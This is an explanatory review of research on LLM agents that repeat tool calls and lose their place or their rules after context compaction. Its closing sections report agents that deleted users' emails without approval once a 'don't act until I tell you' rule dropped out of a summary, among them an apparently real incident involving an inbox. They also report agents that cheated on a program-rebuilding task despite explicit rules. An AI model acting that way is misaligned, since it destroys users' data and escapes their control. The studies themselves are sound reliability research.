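Before comparing actions, the measure evens out differences in spacing and argument order. Step *t* is a looping action if its action *x*ₜ is the same as the action *x*ᵢ at any earlier step *i*, however far back. A run loops if it contains at least one looping action, and the loop rate is the percentage of runs that loop. By contrast, the coding agent OpenHands has a detector that reports an agent as stuck only when the same action has returned the same result four times in a row.

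In one of their examples, an agent had to count clusters of online servers on a grid. It had one tool to find the next unvisited server and another to mark a server as visited. It ran the same search three times and got the same coordinates each time, because it had skipped the step of marking that server. It marked the server later in the run.

If the bank's system fails to respond and the invoice agent tries again successfully, the retry is not a loop because its result is new. Checking twice whether the owner has approved invoice 9 is not a loop either, provided the answer has changed. If the reply is "no answer yet" both times, the second check counts as a loop, even though checking again was reasonable.

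The definition can also miss the repeats that matter most, because it suits calls that look something up better than calls that change something. If an agent pays invoice 7 twice, the second payment counts as a loop when the bank returns "paid" both times, but not when it returns a new receipt number each time, because the two results then differ.

Chen and colleagues also tried broader definitions of a repeat, and their results support the narrow one. Calls that nearly matched an earlier call appeared in about three quarters of runs. When the agent had its full history, these near-duplicates were more common in successful runs, so they look like ordinary exploration.

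### How often agents repeat themselves

In the MAST study of teams of agents, Cemri and colleagues found that step repetition was the most common of 14 failure modes, making up 15.7% of the failures they labelled. This percentage doesn't measure how likely a run is to contain a repeat.

*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how a network of government AI institutes tested agents on cybersecurity puzzles. The models tested included two open-source ones, called E and F. A run counted as repetitive if the agent made the same tool call with the same arguments in three or more consecutive turns. This happened in 28.9% of Model E's runs and 12.4% of Model F's.

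The count ignores the results of the calls. In one example, the agent typed "HEAD NORTH" three times, which could have been useful moves if the puzzle was a text adventure. Another example is harder to justify: Model E wrote that it was giving up, then wrote it again in the same words because the run had not ended. Consecutive passages of reasoning were nearly identical at some point in 55.3% of Model E's runs, compared with 3.6% of Model F's.

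*TIDE* (2026), a method for diagnosing agents from their logs, measures the share of actions that an agent wastes in loops. It counts an action only if it belongs to a cycle that returns the agent to an earlier state and repeats the cycle immediately before it. For the small model Qwen3-4B-Instruct, the share was 32.0% on FrozenLake, a puzzle where the agent must cross a grid without falling into a hole, and 36.7% in a simulated online shop. For DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, it was at most 0.2% in all five environments tested.

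Larger models in the same family usually looped less. The 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 wasted 5.7% of its actions in the shop, less than the small version, but did slightly worse than the small version on FrozenLake, at 37.7%. Written reasoning didn't reliably help either. The reasoning version of the small model wasted far fewer actions in the shop (4.5%) but more when rearranging blocks (28.5%, compared with 15.8% without reasoning).

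Agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen had more trouble. In tests on a desktop computer, 36.8% of the actions taken by a system that combined GPT-4o with a smaller model for locating buttons were in loops. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the figure was 1.4% in the same tests but 21.6% in a separate set of Windows tasks. For most of the agents studied, about half of the looping actions were clicks, which suggests the agents often missed the button they meant to press.

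In *MIRAGE-Bench*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested whether an agent that is already repeating itself will stop. They collected runs in which agents had repeated an ineffective action, and cut each run off at the third repetition, or at the sixth for more extreme cases. They then gave the history up to that point to a range of models and asked each for the next action. A separate model judged whether the reply repeated the action with no sign of having noticed the repetition. The rates of such repetition, with both cutoffs combined, were 22.7% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 34.5% for GPT-4o and 59.1% for Llama-3.1-70B.

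In one of these histories, an agent looking for an order kept trying to click a link that did not exist. It first reasoned that it needed page 2, then page 1, then page 2 again. Because its stated purpose changed each time, checking only its reasoning would have missed the repetition.

These rates measure how often the models recovered from trouble, not how often trouble starts. The models, which date from 2024 and 2025, also had to continue histories written mostly by other models.

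### When the record is missing

The simplest explanation for a repeat is that the agent can no longer see the first attempt. Chen and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on CodeGym, a collection of programming problems that an agent solves through a series of tool calls. They rebuilt 300 histories from runs in which the harness had already compacted the context, ending each just before the agent's next choice. They made two versions of each history, one with the record of the latest completed call and its result and one without it, and sampled eight next actions from each version. The agent repeated that call 3.3% of the time when the record was present and 48.8% of the time when it was missing.

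This effect is large. Removing the latest record leaves the agent with the same information it had when it chose the recorded action, so a consistent agent will often make the same choice again. The effect therefore doesn't show that the agent reasons badly when a record is missing.

The wording of the record had little effect on how often the agent repeated a call. At 150 points where the agent had looped, Chen and colleagues compared several versions of the same length. The agent repeated the call 15.3% of the time with the original record, 17.6% with a one-line statement of the action and its result, and 16.5% with that statement inside the summary. With no record, it repeated the call 43.3% of the time.

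Another experiment tested for something like the slip in which people mistake thinking of an action for doing it. The agent chose a certain action 73.7% of the time when it had not yet carried it out, and 73.9% of the time when it also had a note that it had proposed the action but not run it. This model, at least, did not treat a planned payment as one already made.

Qwen3-8B looped more often when the harness compacted its history more. With its full history, it looped in 29.0% of runs. When the harness summarised older steps once the history passed 8,192 tokens, it looped in 51.0%. The rate rose to 57.3% with a threshold of 4,096 tokens and 64.7% with 2,048.

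### When the record is in view

In the 29.0% of runs that looped with the full history, the agent had every earlier call and result in its context but still made a call whose answer it already had. Missing records therefore cannot explain these loops.

The same thing happens in compacted runs. Chen and colleagues found repeated calls in 57.3% of these runs and split them by what the agent could see. In 25.2% of all compacted runs, the agent repeated a call that was still verbatim in its context. In the other 32.1%, every call it repeated had already gone into a summary. The 25.2% is close to the rate with full history, so compaction seems to add to an existing problem.

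The record of an action may also lose influence as more text comes between it and the agent's next choice. Immediately after carrying out an action, the agent chose it again in 4.9% of samples. At the later point where the agent had looped, the figure was 16.5%, even with the full history restored. But the situation had also changed by then, so the agent may have had a new reason to choose the action, and the experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

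An agent that repeats a call while the record of the earlier one is in view resembles the people who pressed Q more than the person at the cabinet. The agent looking for unvisited servers kept meeting the situation that called for a search. But the resemblance is only in behaviour. In Scullin's explanation, a cue triggers a stored intention, and nobody has shown that anything similar happens inside Qwen3-8B.

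The agent used its record to some extent and could often tell a useful retry from a useless one. Chen and colleagues found 80 points where an earlier repeat had returned something new, so trying again made sense. With the full record available, the agent repeated the call at 51.7% of these points, compared with 16.5% of the looping points.

### When repetition feeds itself

Language models tend to repeat text. *Learning to Break the Loop* (Xu et al., 2022) found that each repetition of a sentence makes the model more likely to produce it again. In Sinha's running totals, earlier errors similarly made later ones more likely. If tool calls work the same way, one accidental repeat could start a long series of repeats.

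*Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis et al., 2025) traces looping, in which a model gets stuck while reasoning, partly to imperfect learning. When the step that makes progress is hard to learn, the model gives too much probability to an easy step that leads back to the start. The researchers also found that a model's errors tend to recur, so it keeps choosing the same few actions. Sampling at a higher temperature, which makes the model's choices more random, reduced looping but left the reasoning longer than necessary.

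Some evidence from agents fits this account. Looping runs of Qwen3-8B contained an average of 6.5 looping actions, so repeats come in groups. *TIDE* reports that models' choices had lower entropy during loops, with probability concentrated on fewer actions, and interprets this as overconfidence. It compares steps inside loops with steps outside them, so it doesn't establish that entropy falls before a loop begins, as it would have to for a harness to predict loops from it.

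An unchanged environment could produce the same pattern. If a search changes nothing, the agent faces almost the same situation as before and may search again for the same reason. It would then get stuck even if its earlier repeats did not make further ones more likely.

Among other remedies, Chen and colleagues tried raising the temperature to 0.7 and penalizing words the agent had already used, either of which should help an agent escape a pattern. Neither lowered the loop rate, which was 63.3% with the higher temperature and 65.7% with the penalty, though each raised the share of tasks solved from 25.1% to about 29%. The tendency to repeat text is therefore unlikely to be the main cause of this agent's loops.

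Greater variety also came with lower scores. When Seah and colleagues raised Model E's temperature from 0.55 to 1.15, the number of distinct tool messages rose by about 142% and the model's average score fell by about 39%.

### How a small risk adds up

A small chance of error at each step adds up here too, as it did in the running totals. If *p* is now the chance that a step is a needless repeat, and it stays the same whatever happened before, the chance of at least one repeat in *T* steps is

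1 − (1 − *p*)^*T*

If *p* is 1%, a run of 12 steps has an 11% chance of containing a repeat. For 100 steps the chance is 63%, and for 500 it is over 99%.

But the steps in real runs are not independent, and the formula greatly overestimates how many runs loop in Chen and colleagues' data. In compacted runs, 24.8% of Qwen3-8B's actions were looping actions, and a run lasted 15 steps on average. The formula predicts that about 99% of these runs would loop, but only 57.0% did. With full history, 6.6% of actions were looping actions, and a run lasted about 12 steps. The formula predicts that 56% of these runs would loop, but only 28.6% did.

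Many runs had no repeats, but an agent that had repeated a call once was likely to do so again. Tasks also vary in difficulty, and runs vary in length.

Looping also became more common as runs went on. In compacted runs, looping actions made up 4.1% of the first five steps and 42.8% of steps 16 to 20. With full history, the share rose from 2.3% to 13.9%. A longer history contains more calls that an agent could repeat, and the longest runs are often already stuck. A short test of the invoice agent would therefore underestimate looping in a long job.

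Looping runs also fail more often. Qwen3-8B failed 85% of its looping runs and 68% of the others, while Gemini 3.1 Pro failed 48% and 12%. Loops don't necessarily cause the whole gap, because a hard task can cause both the loop and the failure, and Seah and colleagues found more repetition on hard tasks. In Chen and colleagues' full-history runs, repeats that returned something new were also associated with failure, and more strongly than loops were (odds ratios of 2.00 and 1.62).

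### Remedies that leave the model unchanged

If a missing record causes repetition, a better record should reduce it. Chen and colleagues compared several ways of improving the record with changes to how the agent runs and with extra training. The figures in the table are for Qwen3-8B on 300 CodeGym tasks. The harness compacted the history at 4,096 tokens in every row except the first.

| Method | Runs that loop | Tasks solved | Steps per task |
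|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 29.0% | 31.7% | 12.2 |
| Ordinary summary | 57.3% | 25.1% | 15.0 |
| Summary with a trace of every call | 52.0% | 25.0% | 14.2 |
| Summary with warnings about past actions | 54.0% | 24.0% | 14.1 |
| Summary with a ledger of past actions | 62.7% | 23.3% | 15.5 |
| Retrieval of older steps from storage | 42.7% | 27.7% | 13.3 |
| Blocker for duplicate calls | 46.7% (attempts) | 25.3% | 14.7 |
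| Reflection when stuck | 55.3% | 24.3% | 14.6 |
| Reminder when stuck | 58.7% | 23.7% | 14.9 |
| Training on the agent's own loops | 6.1% | 25.9% | 4.7 |

The lists of past actions had little or no effect. With 300 tasks, chance alone could produce differences of five or six points, so there is no good evidence that the trace helped or that the ledger did harm. This is surprising because a one-line record worked nearly as well as the original in the removal experiment. But the researchers wrote the records in that experiment, whereas here the agent's own model wrote the summaries and could leave things out. The removal experiment also measured only a single choice, and a record that prevents most repeats at each step can still fail once in a long run.

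The blocker refuses to run a duplicate call and returns the earlier result with a warning. The 46.7% figure includes the refused attempts. Counting only the calls that ran, 5.7% of runs looped. The agent still proposed duplicate calls about as often, in 71.3% of tasks with the blocker and 69.8% without it, and it solved no more tasks.

The blocker saved almost no computing, since the model still had to write each refused call. It is more useful when the concern is paying a supplier twice, because it stops the second payment. Blocking every duplicate call wouldn't suit the invoice agent, though, because its second check on the owner's approval would then return the old answer.

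Prompted reflection means asking the model to criticise its own behaviour when a detector finds it stuck. The loop rate can understate how well this works, because a stuck agent has usually repeated a call already, and the run then counts as a loop whatever the agent does next. But reflection also didn't shorten the runs much or help the agent solve more tasks, and neither did a plain reminder. Ending the run as soon as the agent got stuck lowered the share of tasks solved to 21.7%, so some stuck agents would have recovered.

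### Training an agent on its own loops

DeLoop, the training method that gives Chen and colleagues' paper its name, relies on the fact that agents sometimes escape from a loop without help. The escape provides an example of what the agent should have done earlier.

1. The researchers run the agent on training tasks, with compaction switched on.
2. The detector finds every looping action.
3. For each one, a program looks for the first later action that is neither a looping action nor the same call. If the run contains none, the program discards the example.
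4. The program pairs the two actions with the history that came before the looping action. The looping action is the one to avoid, and the later action is the one to prefer.
5. The researchers train the model on these pairs with direct preference optimisation, a standard method for teaching a model to favour one response over another.

In the server example, the pair is the repeated search and the later call that marked the server as visited. Pairs need no human labeling and can come from failed runs, as 82.6% of the 8,000 pairs for Qwen3-8B did.

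For one pair, with history *x*, preferred action *y*⁺ and looping action *y*⁻, training minimises

−log σ( β [ log( π(*y*⁺|*x*) / π₀(*y*⁺|*x*) ) − log( π(*y*⁻|*x*) / π₀(*y*⁻|*x*) ) ] )

Here π is the probability that the model in training assigns to an action, and π₀ is the probability that a frozen copy of the original model assigns to the same action. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β is a constant set to 0.05. The loss falls as the model comes to favour *y*⁺ over *y*⁻ more strongly than the original did.

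Both actions in the pair matter. The model looped in 6.1% of runs when the researchers trained it on the proper pairs. The rate was 37.7% when they trained it only to imitate the preferred action, and 41.9% when they kept the looping action but replaced the preferred one with a random action from the same history.

The trained agent also took far fewer steps, which matters because an agent can avoid loops by doing very little. With a higher learning rate, the loop rate fell to 0.7%, but the agent averaged 1.6 steps per task and solved only 19.3% of tasks. Chen and colleagues prove a general limit on how many actions an agent can take while keeping loops rare. Suppose that, whatever the agent can see, each working action after the first compaction has at least a probability δ of being a repeat. To average no more than ε looping actions per task, the agent can then average at most ε/δ working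 actions after that point. With δ at 0.2 and ε at 0.1, that is half an action per task. The only way to reduce loops without taking fewer actions is to get better at telling new actions from old ones.

DeLoop seems to do some of both. The trained agent looped less than the original at every stage of a run and in runs of similar length. Among runs of 11 to 20 steps, the loop rate fell from 69.1% to 29.2%. But at points where the original agent had looped, the trained one ended the task 24.0% of the time, up from 3.6%, and was hardly any more likely to take the action that had broken the loop. On the tasks it finished very early, it was right as often as the original, which had taken about 13 steps, so most of the original's extra steps on those tasks had not helped.

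For an agent that makes payments, stopping early could be worse than looping. In one experiment, a note that the agent had proposed an action but not run it made no difference to the original model. In the model trained against repetition, the same note lowered the chance of taking the action from 61.4% to 41.0%. The training may have taught the model to treat some planned actions as finished. The trained model also made fewer worthwhile retries.

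The evidence for the method is stronger in larger models. Qwen3-32B's loop rate fell from 38.5% to 12.9%, and the share of tasks it solved rose from 37.7% to 44.8%. The model still took nearly nine steps per task. A version of DeLoop with training pairs from other kinds of task cut the share of web research queries with loops from 22.4% to 1.2%, with no loss of accuracy. Results were weaker in ScienceWorld, a simulated science laboratory, where the agent still looped in 83.5% of runs.

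Training and blocking also work together. With both in place, Qwen3-8B looped in 1.3% of runs and solved 27.7% of tasks.

### Larger models and longer contexts

Most of these figures come from models with 8 to 32 billion parameters and a history limit of 4,096 tokens. Anthropic's default threshold for automatic compaction, 150,000 tokens, is more than 36 times as high. An agent with that threshold would keep its original records much longer, so loops caused by missing records should be rarer in a job of the same length.

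Chen and colleagues also ran several Gemini models, with an even lower limit of 1,400 tokens because these models finished the tasks with shorter histories. On the same 139 tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro's loop rate rose from 33.1% with full histories to 61.9% with compaction. For Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the rate rose only from 40.8% to 47.1%. The rate for Gemini 3.1 Pro nearly triples if all its full-history runs are compared with only the compacted runs that grew long enough to need a summary, but longer runs loop more anyway.

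Chen and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro looped in 21.3% of all runs, even with its full history available. *TIDE* reports near-zero figures for the older Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it counts only actions in cycles that repeat back to back, while Chen and colleagues count a run as a loop if it repeats a single lookup. The two results may be compatible, because a strong model could easily look something up twice without getting stuck.

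None of these studies gives a repetition rate for a 2026 model from OpenAI or Anthropic, and none measures an agent over hundreds of steps with a compaction threshold as high as Anthropic's default. The low rates for the strongest models in *TIDE* suggest that getting stuck may become rare. But a payment agent must avoid even a single repeat, because it can send the money twice.

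## Losing one's place after an interruption or a summary

Losing one's place in a task can lead to repeating a finished step, or to resuming too far along and skipping one. People make both errors after interruptions, and psychologists have measured how short an interruption can be and still cause them. For an agent, the nearest equivalent seems to be compaction, when the harness replaces the agent's history with a summary. The comparison explains some of the errors that follow compaction, but not why agents also lose the rules of the job, which people rarely forget after an interruption.

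### How people find their place again

Older models of problem solving assumed that people keep unfinished goals in a stack, like plates, with the newest on top. Finishing one goal uncovers the one before it, so someone with such a memory would always return to the right point. Altmann and Trafton (2002), in *Memory for goals*, argued that the stack made computer models easier to build but had little evidence behind it, and that people remember goals the same way they remember everything else.

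In their theory, every goal in memory has a level of activation, and the most active goal directs behaviour. Goals fade slowly, so finished and abandoned ones remain in memory as clutter. The interference level is the average activation of the strongest of these old goals. A goal above this level usually directs behaviour, but activation fluctuates at random, so an old goal is sometimes the most active and directs behaviour instead.

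To take up a new goal, a person has to make it stronger in memory than competing goals, which takes time. If they make it too strong, it keeps competing with later goals after it is finished. They can recover the goal they set aside only with help from a cue. The cue has to be present when they leave the task, so that it becomes linked to the goal, and again when they return. A bookkeeper who glances at invoice 7 as the phone rings may be reminded of her place when she sees it after the call, but not if a colleague has put it away.

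Altmann and Trafton tested the theory against people's times and errors in the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which players move disks between pegs and must repeatedly set one goal aside to pursue another. Hodgetts and Jones (2006) later interrupted people during a related puzzle, the Tower of London. People took longer to return to a goal when it had been suspended longer or when the interruption was more complex.

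### Interruptions of a few seconds

Sequence errors are hard to study in everyday routines because people rarely make them. Altmann, Trafton and Hambrick (2014), in *Momentary Interruptions Can Derail the Train of Thought*, mention an earlier study that needed 50 real cups of coffee to collect enough errors. They designed a task in which people lose their place more often.

The word UNRAVEL gives the order of seven steps, and after L the cycle starts again at U. Each screen shows a letter and a digit. At step U the person reports whether a character is underlined or italic, at N whether the letter is near the start of the alphabet or far from it, and at R whether a character is red or yellow. Every screen contains the features for all seven steps, so the person can't tell from it which step is due. Each possible answer has its own key, so the key a person presses shows which step they thought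 they were on.

About every six steps, a box appeared and the student had to type a few characters into it before going on. Each of the 300 students had about 40 such interruptions. Typing four characters took 4.4 seconds on average and tripled the rate of sequence errors (doing the wrong step) on the next step. Typing two took 2.8 seconds, about as long as one step of the task, and doubled the rate. The interruptions did not increase errors within a step, such as answering "red" for a yellow character.

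Altmann and colleagues scored each step against the one before it. Someone who does U, then R, then A has skipped N. This counts as one error, at R, because A correctly follows R. Someone who does U twice has repeated a step. People made errors in both directions, usually by a small number of steps, though this pattern was weaker just after an interruption. Both directions count the same in the laboratory task, but at work they can do very different harm. For example, a bookkeeper can pay a supplier twice by going back a step, or not at all by jumping ahead.

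Errors increased only on the first step after an interruption. Response times rose much less than errors did, so people often had little sign that they had lost their place. HealthDay's *Even Brief Interruptions Dramatically Increase Errors* quotes the psychologists' conclusion that people may resume "without obvious hesitation" but at a different point.

### Whether compaction is an interruption

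When people suspend a goal, their memory of it fades and competes with whatever they did in the meantime. A pause alone doesn't affect an agent this way, because the model starts from the same text whether the harness sends the context immediately or a week later. Unrelated text in the context can interrupt an agent much as a phone call interrupts a person. In the counter experiment, blocks of such text made small models lose count.

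Compaction can make an agent lose its place even without a delay or a competing task, because it replaces the record of where the agent was with a description. The agent is then more like a nurse starting a shift with only a colleague's notes than a person returning to an interrupted task. The theory of memory for goals may still suggest why a description is a poor substitute. The agent formed its plans while the original tool results were in view, so those results could work as cues for resuming the plans, and compaction removes them.

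An agent can lose its place, the rules for each step, or both. The students in the UNRAVEL experiment lost only their place, because they had the rules on a sheet beside the computer throughout and the order of the steps spelled an English word they knew.

### What agents do after a summary

The obvious explanation for errors after compaction is that the summary left out facts the agent needed. Min, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents*, studied agents in AppWorld, a collection of simulated everyday apps. Missing facts should matter less there, because an agent can usually look up information it has lost. The model MiniMax-M3 carried out the tasks and wrote the summaries, using the compaction procedure from OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant.

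At 590 points where compaction had occurred, Min and colleagues restored the apps to the same state and let the agent continue for up to five actions. In some copies the agent had the latest stretch of history in its original form, and in others it had the new summary. On the first action, agents with the summary made about 11 more blocked actions per 100 (actions the app rejected with an error) and about 3 more exact repeats of earlier calls per 100. The gap in repeats grew at the second action. Both kinds of error stayed more common with the summary over all five actions. One plausible sequence is that the agent acts on a faulty picture of the situation, gets an error, and then looks things up again.

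The students, by contrast, were back to normal by their second step. Part of the difference comes from the scoring, which counted no further errors if a student continued correctly from the wrong place. But students also had a fresh memory of the step they had just taken, while a faulty summary stays in the agent's context until the next compaction.

The agents also had trouble recognising the end of a job. Min and colleagues took runs with at least one compaction and sampled the agent's next action at the decision just before each run ended. They drew ten samples with each of three contexts, including the summary and the full history. At the tightest limit, about 2,000 tokens, the agent ended the run in 44.6% of samples with the summary and 66.6% with the full history. An invoice agent that continues after finishing its work might do a harmless extra lookup or pay someone again.

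The researchers tested how much recent events still influence an agent's choices after being summarized. They compared the agent's choices under the full history with its choices when the latest stretch of history was kept word for word, summarized, or left out. On their scale, 0 means the same choices and 1 means no overlap. The difference was 0.149 when the latest stretch stayed word for word, 0.233 when it was summarized, and 0.289 when it was left out. By this measure, the summary kept only about 40% of the original text's influence. The summary may have omitted or distorted something, or the agent may have used the summary poorly, and the study doesn't fully separate these explanations.

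Compaction also made success less predictable. On 168 test tasks, the agent with its full history solved 94.0% at least once in two attempts and 77.4% both times. With summaries and a limit of about 4,000 tokens, the figures fell to 83.3% and 59.5%. So a single successful trial of the invoice agent wouldn't be much reassurance once its jobs grow long enough to need compaction.

### Why recent steps can do as well as a summary

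A cruder way to shorten a history is to delete the oldest part and keep the most recent steps unchanged. In the test of stopping, agents with histories shortened this way ended the run in 77.2% of samples, more often than with the full history. On 147 AppWorld tasks, they did as well as agents with summaries, or slightly better, at limits of roughly 4,000, 8,000 and 16,000 tokens.

Min and colleagues suggest that the raw steps keep the agent from losing its place. The last few calls and results show what has just happened and in what order, whereas a summary replaces this with a general account of past progress and future plans. Deleting old facts does little harm in AppWorld because the agent can fetch them again.

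Agents with only recent steps were better at stopping than agents with summaries, but at about 2,000 tokens they completed only 42.2% of tasks, compared with 72.8%. On the separate set of 168 test tasks, with a limit of about 4,000 tokens, the results also depended on task difficulty and the model. The table gives the percentage of these tasks solved, averaged over two attempts. Each model wrote its own summaries.

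| Model and context | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M3, full history | 95.6 | 75.4 | 85.7 |
| MiniMax-M3, recent steps only | 92.1 | 33.3 | 63.7 |
| MiniMax-M3, summary | 87.7 | 60.3 | 71.4 |
| Kimi-K2.7-Code, full history | 93.9 | 77.8 | 82.7 |
| Kimi-K2.7-Code, recent steps only | 93.0 | 27.8 | 58.3 |
| Kimi-K2.7-Code, summary | 80.7 | 25.4 | 46.1 |

On easy tasks, having only the recent steps was almost as good as having the whole history, and summaries did some harm. On hard tasks, which tend to run longer, the recent steps alone were far from enough. MiniMax-M3's summaries helped a good deal on the hard tasks, but Kimi's did not. Keeping the last few steps word for word and summarising the rest seems a sensible compromise, and some harnesses already do this.

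*T1* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes an accident during the training of another agent. The requested length of the summaries didn't fit the space available, so 98.3% of attempts to write a full summary failed, and the harness fell back on a short fragment of the history. Agents repeated finished work, the average run grew from 22 turns to 30, and more runs hit their time limit. This wasn't a controlled experiment, but it shows how such a problem could be misdiagnosed. Someone who saw only the longer runs might have added a penalty for length, which would have left the memory problem in place.

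### Progress that survives in files

For the benchmark *CompAct-Bench*, Chen and colleagues took 200 tasks that an agent had solved in all three attempts. They stopped a successful run a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through, and had one of twelve models compress the run's history to about a tenth of its length. The agent then continued from that point and finished 56.7% of the tasks on average. With the best summariser, Claude Opus 5, it finished 68.5%.

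The test is strict because the agent could take no more actions than the original run. If it lost its place, it had no spare actions to find it again. Some of the tasks might also have failed on a fourth attempt without compaction.

The success rate for web research fell from 52.9% when compaction came a quarter of the way through the run to 34.6% when it came three quarters of the way through. For programming, it rose from 64.0% to 86.1%. This is probably because edits to files outlast the context, while research findings usually don't.

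Chen and colleagues tested this explanation by giving the agent no history and no summary. Three quarters of the way through a programming task, it succeeded 71.9% of the time with the partly finished files, but only 15.6% of the time when it had to start from the original files with the same few actions. Adding the summary to the partly finished files raised the success rate to 86.1%, so the files didn't contain everything. A quarter of the way through the task, adding the summary didn't improve the success rate.

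Agents with enough time may therefore recover from compaction almost completely. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) gave stronger models long jobs in the coding harness OpenCode. The agents had up to ten hours to reproduce a research paper's results or train a small language model, and six hours to rebuild a program they could run but not read. The researchers varied when compaction began, from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens.

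Scores hardly changed for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which both have windows of about a million tokens. GPT-5.4 went through about 15 compactions per run at the lowest threshold and about 2 at the highest. On the research papers, the older GPT-5.3-Codex, with a 400,000-token window, scored only 0.38 at the lowest threshold, compared with about 0.60 at thresholds of 260,000 tokens and above. Gemini 3.1 Pro rarely filled enough of its context to need compaction, so its results are weak evidence about the effect of compaction. With only three papers, two programs and two runs per setting, the study could easily have missed a modest effect.

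None of the alternative compaction methods reliably beat an ordinary summary written by the same model, and some did worse. GPT-5.4's score on the papers fell from 0.59 to 0.43 when the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the summaries, while Claude Opus 4.6 was largely unaffected.

These results fit the lower scores in *CompAct-Bench*. An agent that has lost its place in a programming job can get back to the right answer by rereading its files and running its tests, but this takes extra steps. Those steps make it fail when its actions are tightly limited, but don't show up in its score when the limit is several hours.

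### Rules that appear only once

The program-rebuilding task had three rules against cheating. The agent must not copy the original program, must not use the internet, and must write its own implementation. These rules appeared once, in the first message, so after compaction the agent had them only if the summary repeated them.

Salle and colleagues found that an average of 0.92 of the three rules were missing after the first compaction, 1.93 by the tenth and 2.65 by the thirtieth. The prompt for the summary explicitly asked for constraints that should persist. Each new summary builds on the last one, and nothing restores a dropped rule. Part of the increase may also come from the mix of models, since the GPT models compacted more often than Claude and dropped more rules. GPT-5.3-Codex left out an average of 2.73 rules per summary, compared with 1.76 for GPT-5.4 and 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6.

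A language model labelled each rule as present or missing. A person independently labelled 110 of the summaries, and the two sets of labels mostly agreed. Where they differed, the model had usually labelled a rule present when the person labelled it missing, so the losses may be slightly larger than reported.

Salle and colleagues think a summary keeps the work and loses the rules because the model writes down what it needs to continue. An agent has to know which part of the program to build next, but it can keep building without knowing that the internet is off limits. It can't recover that rule from its files, because a half-built program shows what the agent has built, not what it was told not to do. Similarly, the bank can confirm that invoice 8 went out, but it has no record that the owner wants to approve Norbury Print.

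Real conversations show the same pattern. Salle and colleagues examined 44 sessions between people and a coding agent and found 269 instructions that still applied when the session was compacted. The summaries kept 81% of them. They lost only 6.2% of the instructions about what to build, but 35.9% of those about how to work and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone.

An agent can lose a rule without breaking it. Some agents in the program-rebuilding task cheated, but they started before the first compaction, while the rules were still in their context. An experiment with an email inbox gives better evidence that losing rules can change an agent's behaviour.

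Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, asked an agent running on the open model gpt-oss-120b to suggest emails to delete, and added "don't act until I tell you to". Once the context passed 100,000 tokens, the harness compacted it. The user then sent a message such as "continue", which did not approve any deletion. The agent deleted no emails before compaction in any of the 100 sessions, but it deleted emails afterwards in 30 sessions.

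The summary kept the rule in only 25 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 2 of those 25 (8%) and in 28 of the other 75 (37%). When the researchers had the user repeat the rule in the first message after compaction, the number of sessions with deletions fell from 30 to 13. The remaining deletions may have happened because a summary could also change the task. In one session, the summary turned the request for suggestions into a job of deleting promotional emails and spam. Having the rule in context may not be enough if the description of the task contradicts it.

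Wang and colleagues designed this experiment after an incident in February 2026. Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, posted that she had told her OpenClaw agent to confirm before acting and then watched it rapidly deleting her inbox. The experiment can't establish what went wrong in her case, but it shows that compaction can cause this behaviour in an agent that had been following the rule.

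They also measured the loss of rules more broadly, by inserting constraints into long histories and checking whether they survived. On average only 17% did, compared with 81% in the coding sessions. The average covers very different methods, including two that involve no written summary and kept almost nothing, which may explain part of the difference. GPT-5.4-mini, the strongest summariser tested, kept between 6.7% and 98% depending on the prompt and the type of history. The chat histories were also artificial. Each was stitched together from about 128 separate conversations, so a summariser might reasonably treat an instruction from the first one as out of date.

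But artificial histories can't be the whole explanation, because Wang and colleagues also tested 126 constraints that occurred naturally in reports of software problems, and no method kept more than 28.6% of them. The risk evidently depends heavily on the model, the prompt and the job, so developers can't safely assume a single rate.

Rules were more likely to survive if they came late in the conversation, if the user repeated them, or if the wording marked them as important or as applying to the whole session. Even with both markings, one summariser kept only 24.1% of rules in tool-using histories, compared with 9.1% of plainly worded ones.

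### Place markers for agents

People who get a few seconds' warning of an interruption prepare for it and resume faster, and those who get no warning improve with practice. The theory of memory for goals suggests that people who are warned should use those seconds to link the task to something they will see when they come back. A finger on the right line or a note that reads "next: invoice 8" does more than such a cue, because it records the place itself.

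The UNRAVEL experiments included a small, inconclusive test of such markers. Altmann and colleagues expected students who typed digits during the interruption to lose their place less than students who typed letters, because typing digits would make it easier to keep a finger on the key for their last step. The two groups made about the same number of sequence errors, but the researchers didn't report whether any students had kept a finger on the key.

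For an agent, the equivalent is a progress file, such as a list of the payments it has made. The evidence for such files is mostly indirect. *CompAct-Bench* shows the value of saved work such as a half-finished program, but a separate list of completed steps can go out of date more easily. Saving everything doesn't seem to help much. In one alternative that Salle and colleagues tried, the harness wrote the complete history to a file before each compaction and told the agent where to find it. On the research papers, this made little difference to the two models with million-token windows, but GPT-5.3-Codex's score fell from 0.38 to about 0.24.

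An agent can find its place in a complete history, but only if it notices that something is missing and searches for it. A progress file for the invoice agent should be short enough for the harness to insert after every compaction. Having the harness build the list from the bank's records would be safer still.

### Keeping rules out of the summary

The most effective remedy for lost rules in these studies was to record them separately from the summary. Wang and colleagues had a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, read each user message and copy any lasting constraint into a list. After compaction, the harness added the list to the summary. The list contained 90% to 95% of the inserted constraints.

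The list also improved the agent's behaviour. The researchers tested it with questions that had two possible answers, only one of which obeyed the rule. The agent chose correctly about 54% of the time after ordinary compaction, which is close to chance, and 93% to 96% of the time with the list. Reading the users' messages in a history of 100,000 tokens took 13 seconds at most. A list like this also needs a way to remove rules that the user withdraws, or the invoice agent will keep asking about Norbury Print after the owner no longer wants it to.

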